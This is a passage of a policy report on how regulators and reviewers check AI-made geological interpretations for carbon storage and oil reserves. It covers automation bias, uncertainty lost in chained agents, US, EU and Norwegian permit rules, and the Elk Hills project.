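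No published experiment appears to have given geologists correct and incorrect machine-made maps and measured how often they accepted each. The closest evidence comes from medicine. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80 per cent of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20 per cent when it was wrong. The most experienced were right 82 per cent of the time when it was correct and about 45 per cent when it was wrong. Geologists usually have more time and can discuss a map with colleagues, so the effect on them could be smaller. But they also get much less feedback, because nobody drills most of the faults they approve.

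In an invented example, 30 of 300 mapped faults are wrong. A reviewer who judges independently might catch 70 per cent of them and leave 9 in the map. If anchoring on the map cuts the catch rate to 25 per cent, 22 or 23 remain, although the company has a signed approval either way.

Showing reviewers the uncertainty might help, but there is just as little evidence for this. *Does having access to uncertainty information improve geologic interpretation?* (Wilson, Shipley and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment with folded rocks in the Mecca Hills of California. Geologists with at least a master's degree would interpret the folds from drone images marked with measurements of how the layers tilt. Each measurement had one of five grades, from "permissive" (the evidence only doesn't rule an idea out) to "certain". The abstract invites people to take part and gives no results. The experiment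 also concerns the quality of field measurements, so even a clear result would be only indirect evidence about showing reviewers a network's fault probabilities.

With little effort, a reviewer can mark the main faults on a few sections before seeing the model's map. The reviewer then has their own interpretation to compare with the model's and to defend where the two differ. The company can also present two or three maps that fit the data equally well, without labelling one as preferred. Both ideas follow from the research on anchoring but need testing on machine-made maps.

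### Agents that pass work to one another

Companies are starting to connect interpretation software to the programs that use its results. Waters, in *Geoteric and SINTEF collaborate on AI agent platform*, describes a July 2026 plan to link Geoteric's AI interpretation of seismic images to reservoir simulators from SINTEF, a Norwegian research institute. Specialised AI agents would let users move from geology to flow simulation in a single workflow. The partners aim for clearer uncertainty estimates and easier comparison of alternative geological models, but the announcement includes no test results.

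Errors can pass through such a chain even if every program works as designed. Suppose a fault agent examines the 100 square kilometres of storage rock from the earlier example and estimates a 30 per cent chance that faults close it off. The simulator requires a definite map, so a second agent keeps only faults with a probability above 50 per cent and models the rock as an open aquifer. A third agent varies the porosity, runs the simulator and reports a capacity of 90 to 110 million tonnes with 90 per cent confidence. But if the faults are there, the rock can hold only about 25 million tonnes. The range therefore has a 63 per cent chance (0.7 × 0.9) of containing the true capacity, even if the 30 per cent estimate and the porosity calculations are right.

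The second agent caused the problem by turning a probability into a yes or no. The chain could avoid this by carrying several complete fault maps through every step, each with its probability. Automation might make that practical, whereas a team that needs weeks to take one map through to a simulation will rarely do it for 50.

In this example, a person should sign off between the fault map and the simulation grid, where the chain drops the alternatives. The final report no longer shows the closed compartment, so a reviewer could check every figure without finding the mistake. Written reasons like those GeoMind produces for rock types may help someone trace a step, but only if the chain has kept the discarded map.

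The company needs another sign-off before it commits to a well or files a permit application. The reviewer's budget and bonus should not depend on the project, because some Norwegian operators are suspected of inflating forecasts to get fields approved. Approval should lapse when a new well or an unexpected pressure reading contradicts the map.

### What a US storage permit requires of a model

In the United States, wells that inject carbon dioxide for permanent storage need a Class VI permit under the Safe Drinking Water Act. The rules are in the online federal code (eCFR) under *Criteria and Standards Applicable to Class VI Wells* (2010). As of August 2026, they relied on models at almost every stage.

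To characterise the site, the applicant must first submit maps and cross-sections, data on the thickness, porosity and permeability of the storage rock and the seal, and the location of known or suspected faults that may cut the seal. It must also determine that those faults would not interfere with containment. The seal must have no faults or fractures that can carry fluid through it. The rules allow evidence from cores, outcrops, seismic surveys and well logs, and they set no minimum for how well an interpretation must perform on data that were not used to make it.

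The applicant then uses a computer model to draw the area of review, the region where injection could endanger underground drinking water. The application must state the model, its assumptions and the site data. The model must cover how both carbon dioxide and salty water move, including possible routes through faults, fractures and old wells. It must also account for uneven rock, data quality and "their possible impact on model predictions". This is the closest the rule comes to requiring an honest range of predictions, but it doesn't require a probability or a particular number of alternative models.

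If the predicted radius of the area of review is 20 per cent too short, the area leaves out 36 per cent of the ground it should cover, and about the same share of old wells if they are evenly spread. The operator has to find the old wells inside the area, repair them where necessary, and set aside money for repairs and later costs in an amount that accounts for the area. One overconfident forecast can therefore leave faulty wells unrepaired and the fund too small. Operators can provide the money through a trust fund, bond, letter of credit or insurance, or in some cases through their own financial strength.

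After drilling the injection well, the operator must give the regulator any relevant updates to the geological information before injection can start. The well's logs and cores provide a blind test of the forecast in the application, which was made before anyone had drilled there. The rules on permit information require the update but not a comparison with the original forecast. A regulator could ask for one, because those rules let it request any other information.

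During the project, the operator must re-evaluate the area of review at least every five years, or sooner if monitoring or operating conditions warrant it. The operator must then change the area or demonstrate that no change is needed, and keep the modelling inputs and data for ten years. The regulator can also require extra monitoring to improve the model, according to J. J. Keller's *Testing and monitoring requirements*, a commercial copy of another part of the rule. A five-year schedule alone would have been too slow for Snøhvit, where pressure ended injection into the first formation after three years. The requirement to react to monitoring matters more, but it depends on working gauges, and EPA alleged that the gauges in the well that leaked at Decatur had stopped working.

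### Permits move to the states

EPA is handing much of this work to state agencies. It gave the Texas Railroad Commission, the state's oil and gas regulator, authority over Class VI permits (EPA, 2025), and Arizona received similar authority in September 2025. In March 2026, *EPA proposes granting Colorado permitting power for CO2 injection wells* (Anchondo, 2026) described Colorado as in line to become the seventh state with this authority. Wyoming Public Media's *Colorado now has the authority to greenlight injecting carbon dioxide underground* (2026) reported the approval in October.

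EPA had approved 19 Class VI permits by September 2026 and was reviewing 142 applications, a third of them less than a year old, according to *Carbon Capture Is Booming* (Hofmann, 2026). State agencies are considering dozens more. The Texas Railroad Commission's *CO2 Notices* lists six projects, including Bayou Bend East, which has a draft permit to inject 121.5 million tonnes through five offshore wells over 20 years. That averages 6.1 million tonnes a year, more than four times what Gorgon stored in 2024–25, so the forecast of how fast pressure will rise matters a great deal.

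A state programme has to meet the federal requirements, and EPA (2026) found that Colorado's does before proposing to approve it. States can also set stricter rules. The April 2019 version of Wyoming Code of Rules' *Area of review delineation and corrective action* requires operators to re-evaluate the area at least every two years during injection. Texas is taking comments on changes to its storage rules until 9 December 2026.

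The transfer could improve review if a state agency knows the local rock and has drilling records that EPA lacks, or weaken it if a small office has to judge complex models without anyone who can run them. Comparing each project's original pressure forecast with its measurements after a few years would be more useful than counting the permits a state issues, which will not show whether review has improved. Outsiders need data for that comparison. In September 2025, EPA proposed to end the programme that makes storage operators report how much carbon dioxide they receive for injection, according to Global ELR's *EPA Proposes Repeal of GHG Reporting Program* (2025).

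### European storage, Norwegian wells and company reserves

The EU's storage directive, 2009/31/EC, is more explicit about uncertainty than the American rules. It allows a site only if there is no significant risk of leakage. Annex I requires the applicant to build a three-dimensional model of the site, develop a range of scenarios for each parameter and calculate confidence limits. The applicant must also assess uncertainty in the model itself and run several simulations to see how much the result depends on the assumptions. After injection starts, the operator compares the site's behaviour with the forecast and recalibrates the model if the two differ significantly. The operator can hand responsibility for a closed site to the state only if the gas has behaved as modelled.

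These duties would catch a company that submitted one machine-made map with no alternatives, but they might miss a set of scenarios that all came from the same biased prior, such as a range of porosities applied to one incomplete fault map.

Norway requires operators to report, within six months of completing a wildcat exploration well, what they predicted and what they found. The look-back studies that revealed decades of overestimates depend on this requirement. Regulators elsewhere could easily adopt the same rule, because companies already make the forecasts. If operators also recorded whether an AI model produced each forecast, regulators could use the reports to test AI forecasts too.

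In the United States, listed companies face a stricter test when they report proved reserves, the oil and gas they are reasonably certain to recover. If a company uses probabilities, the Securities and Exchange Commission's definition requires at least a 90 per cent chance that production will equal or exceed the estimate. The company may use "reliable technology", which includes computational methods, if field tests have shown consistent and repeatable results in the same formation or a similar one. A fault detector trained on synthetic images and never checked against wells in similar rock would have difficulty meeting that definition. However, the rule covers only what a company tells investors, so the company could still use the same detector to choose where to drill.

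The table compares these rules with what a reviewer needs to know about a model.

| What a reviewer needs | US storage permit | EU storage directive | US proved reserves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the model learned | No specific duty | No specific duty | No specific duty |
| How it did on unseen data | New well data before injection, then monitoring | Monitoring after injection starts | Field tests in the same or similar rock |
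| Other possible answers | Effect of uneven rock and data quality on the forecast | Scenarios and confidence limits | A 90 per cent threshold, if the company uses probabilities |
| Whether software made the interpretation | No specific duty, but the regulator may ask | No specific duty | A general description of the technologies behind large additions |

### Whether AI rules reach this work

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on a list of high-risk uses, including AI used as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. The list does not include choosing a drilling target or a carbon-storage site from a seismic image. Software that controls pressure at a working natural-gas storage site might count as part of gas supply, but a fault map used years earlier to choose that site probably would not.

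The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for the duties on listed uses. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest. The delay makes little difference to geologists whose work is not on the list, but one of the duties would still be useful to them. It requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to stay aware of their tendency to rely on it too much. Over-reliance is also the problem a reviewer faces with a finished fault map.

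Norway's offshore safety rules apply to AI indirectly, by making the company responsible for safety whatever software it uses and by requiring its safety analyses to use recognised and suitable models, methods and data. These rules cover a model that predicts dangerous pressure ahead of a drill bit, but they are much less relevant to one that overstates the amount of oil in a prospect, because a dry well can still be safe.

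Separate technical standards cover AI and carbon storage. DNV, a Norwegian certification company, has one recommended practice for assuring AI-enabled systems and another for storing carbon dioxide underground. The international standards body ISO has ISO/IEC 42001 for managing AI in an organisation and ISO 27914 for geological storage. All four are voluntary unless a contract or regulator makes them binding. Because ISO/IEC 42001 covers management, a certificate doesn't show that a particular fault detector works in a particular basin. A permit authority could link the two sets of standards by requiring an AI assurance report for any model that supports the case that a site will contain the carbon dioxide.

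For now, the main gap is disclosure. The Class VI rules on site characterisation and the area of review don't mention AI, and an applicant can submit a fault map without disclosing that a neural network produced it. The regulator has the power to ask but may not know it has a reason to. A disclosure rule would need a threshold, because nearly all seismic interpretation uses software and people often correct a network's first draft. It could require disclosure when a learned model supplied a fault, seal or rock property that the containment forecast depends on.

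### Elk Hills

In May 2026 California Resources Corporation (CRC), the state's largest oil producer, began injecting carbon dioxide at the Elk Hills oil field in Kern County with a federal permit, before California had adopted its own rules for carbon-storage operators. SB 905, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2022, required the California Air Resources Board to adopt those rules by 1 January 2025, according to the California Water Commission's *SB 905 Implementation* (2023). Machine interpretation has no reported part in the dispute at Elk Hills.

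That same month, the California Air Resources Board published an outline, *Preliminary Concepts of Potential Regulations* (2026). It has sections on monitoring, earthquakes, emergency response, changes in operation and financial responsibility, and defines the period of care after injection as 100 years. No section heading mentions geological interpretation or model testing. CalMatters (2026), a nonprofit news site, reported in August that the board expected to finish the rules by the end of the year. It blamed the delay on staffing.

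The Elk Hills reservoir held oil and gas for millions of years, which is much better evidence of a seal than any map of an untested aquifer. The main worry is the wells, which companies have drilled there since 1910. In 2024 a retired federal geoscientist warned that 204 wells pierced the seal. EPA required CRC's storage venture to plug 200 abandoned wells before injecting, and to monitor continuously for leaks and make the data public.

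The mapping group FracTracker Alliance counted 913 oil and gas wells, most of them unplugged, within a mile of the four injection wells. The count doesn't show how many of those wells reach the seal, so it cannot be compared directly with the 200 that EPA wanted plugged. Forrest Smith, a petroleum engineer, told CalMatters that federal rules require regular integrity tests only on the injection wells, which leaves much of the checking of old wells to the company.

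CRC's forecasts may not be properly tested until injection has gone on for a long time. Inside Climate News' *California's First Carbon Capture Project Is Up and Running* reports that the company's gas plant will supply up to 100,000 tonnes a year, while the first phase can hold 38 million. At that rate, the first five years would use 1.3 per cent of the capacity. Pressure readings that matched the forecast would be reassuring about the rock close to the wells, but would be little guide to how a nearly full reservoir would behave. Five years at the planned maximum of 1.5 million tonnes a year would use about 20 per cent of the capacity and be a much stronger test of the forecast.

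CRC has posted a $9.1 million letter of credit for plugging wells and looking after the site, and bought $24.6 million of insurance for emergencies. Filling the first phase fast enough could earn $3.2 billion in federal tax credits, according to CalMatters. The letter of credit and insurance total $33.7 million, about 1 per cent of that. Whether this is enough depends on the forecast of what could go wrong, so the comparison alone doesn't prove that the cover is too small. A site with well-plugged wells may never need it.

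It is also unclear who would take charge of a leak through an old well. The state agency CalGEM regulates those wells, but under its emergency plan, CRC must notify EPA. California Air Resources Board (2026) lists gaps that SB 905 is meant to fill, including the lack of stringent liability rules, air and community safety standards, and public project tracking.

In early November a Kern County judge, Marcos Camacho, ruled that the county's October 2024 approval of the project had violated state environmental law. CalMatters' *Court rules against California’s first carbon capture project* (2026) reports that, among other faults, the review had not analysed the industries expected to supply the carbon dioxide. Center for Biological Diversity's *Court Rules California's First Major Carbon Capture Project Violates Law* (2026), a statement from one of the groups that sued, says that CRC must stop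 all operations until it complies. But the judgment was not yet final, and CRC's tracker indicated on 5 November that injection was continuing. CRC intends to fight the ruling.

The court faulted an environmental review, so the ruling is not evidence that the reservoir leaks or that the federal model is wrong. But CRC began injecting carbon dioxide, which is hard to bring back up, while a basic approval was still in dispute. At 100,000 tonnes a year, it would have had roughly 50,000 tonnes underground by the end of November.

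### Arguments over stricter duties

Industry groups argue that new state rules would duplicate federal ones. CalMatters reports that Jon Kendrick made this argument for the California Chamber of Commerce at a meeting in June. CRC also asked the air board not to add broader requirements. The objection is reasonable where two agencies would require the same report in different formats. But the federal permit exists mainly to protect drinking water. Michelle Ghafar, a lawyer for groups suing over Elk Hills, argues that no single agency reviews all of the project's risks, including carbon dioxide that escapes above ground.

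The length of monitoring is also disputed. CRC plans to track groundwater and the plume for 50 years after injection, and argues that the risk is lower once the plume has settled. Physics generally supports this, because pressure falls after injection stops. But judging whether a particular plume has settled requires interpretation, and experts struggled to explain the plume at Sleipner even after repeated surveys. A regulator could end monitoring only once several consecutive surveys match a forecast made beforehand, rather than after a fixed period. Companies might object that the cost would then be open-ended and harder to insure.

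Regulators worry about delay and about their own limits. One of EPA's aims for 2026 is to approve energy projects quickly. In California, Anna Caballero, the senator who wrote SB 905, asked agencies not to hold up projects already under way while they drafted the rules. Matthew Botill of the air board told CalMatters that the board lacked the budget to hire enough experts to meet the deadline, and would have no authority to approve or block projects even with rules in place. During a delay, carbon dioxide that a company could have stored safely goes into the air. But EPA is reviewing 11 more projects in California, so a weakness in the rules could affect many sites before anyone notices it.

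Environmental groups want independent checks. The air board's outline doesn't specify whether anyone outside the company would have to verify its monitoring, and environmental-justice advocate Katie Valenzuela asked what rules are worth without a way to ensure companies follow them. Some critics want more than better rules, and more accurate maps of the rock would not answer their objections. E&E News' *California carbon capture plan draws industry cheers, environmental backlash* reports warnings that carbon storage could prolong fossil fuel production, and Consumer Watchdog (2026) also objects to the danger of the pipelines.

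None of these parties has asked for special duties on machine-made interpretations. A company could reasonably object that such duties would treat a tested network more strictly than an untested geologist, even though human interpreters have a poor record. It might also use a less accurate manual map to avoid the paperwork. The best reply is to require companies to report, for every interpretation, how it was made, how that method has performed on unseen wells, and what else could fit the data. Human interpreters whose forecasts have never been tested would also have to disclose that.

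Vendors may refuse to disclose their training data, which they regard as a trade secret. A regulator could accept the data in confidence or ask for a local test instead. For such a test, the operator could file the model's predictions of the seal's depth and thickness and the storage rock's porosity before logging its new injection well. One well is a weak test, but it can expose a gross error before injection begins. If the regulator published the predictions with the results, they would also build a public record.
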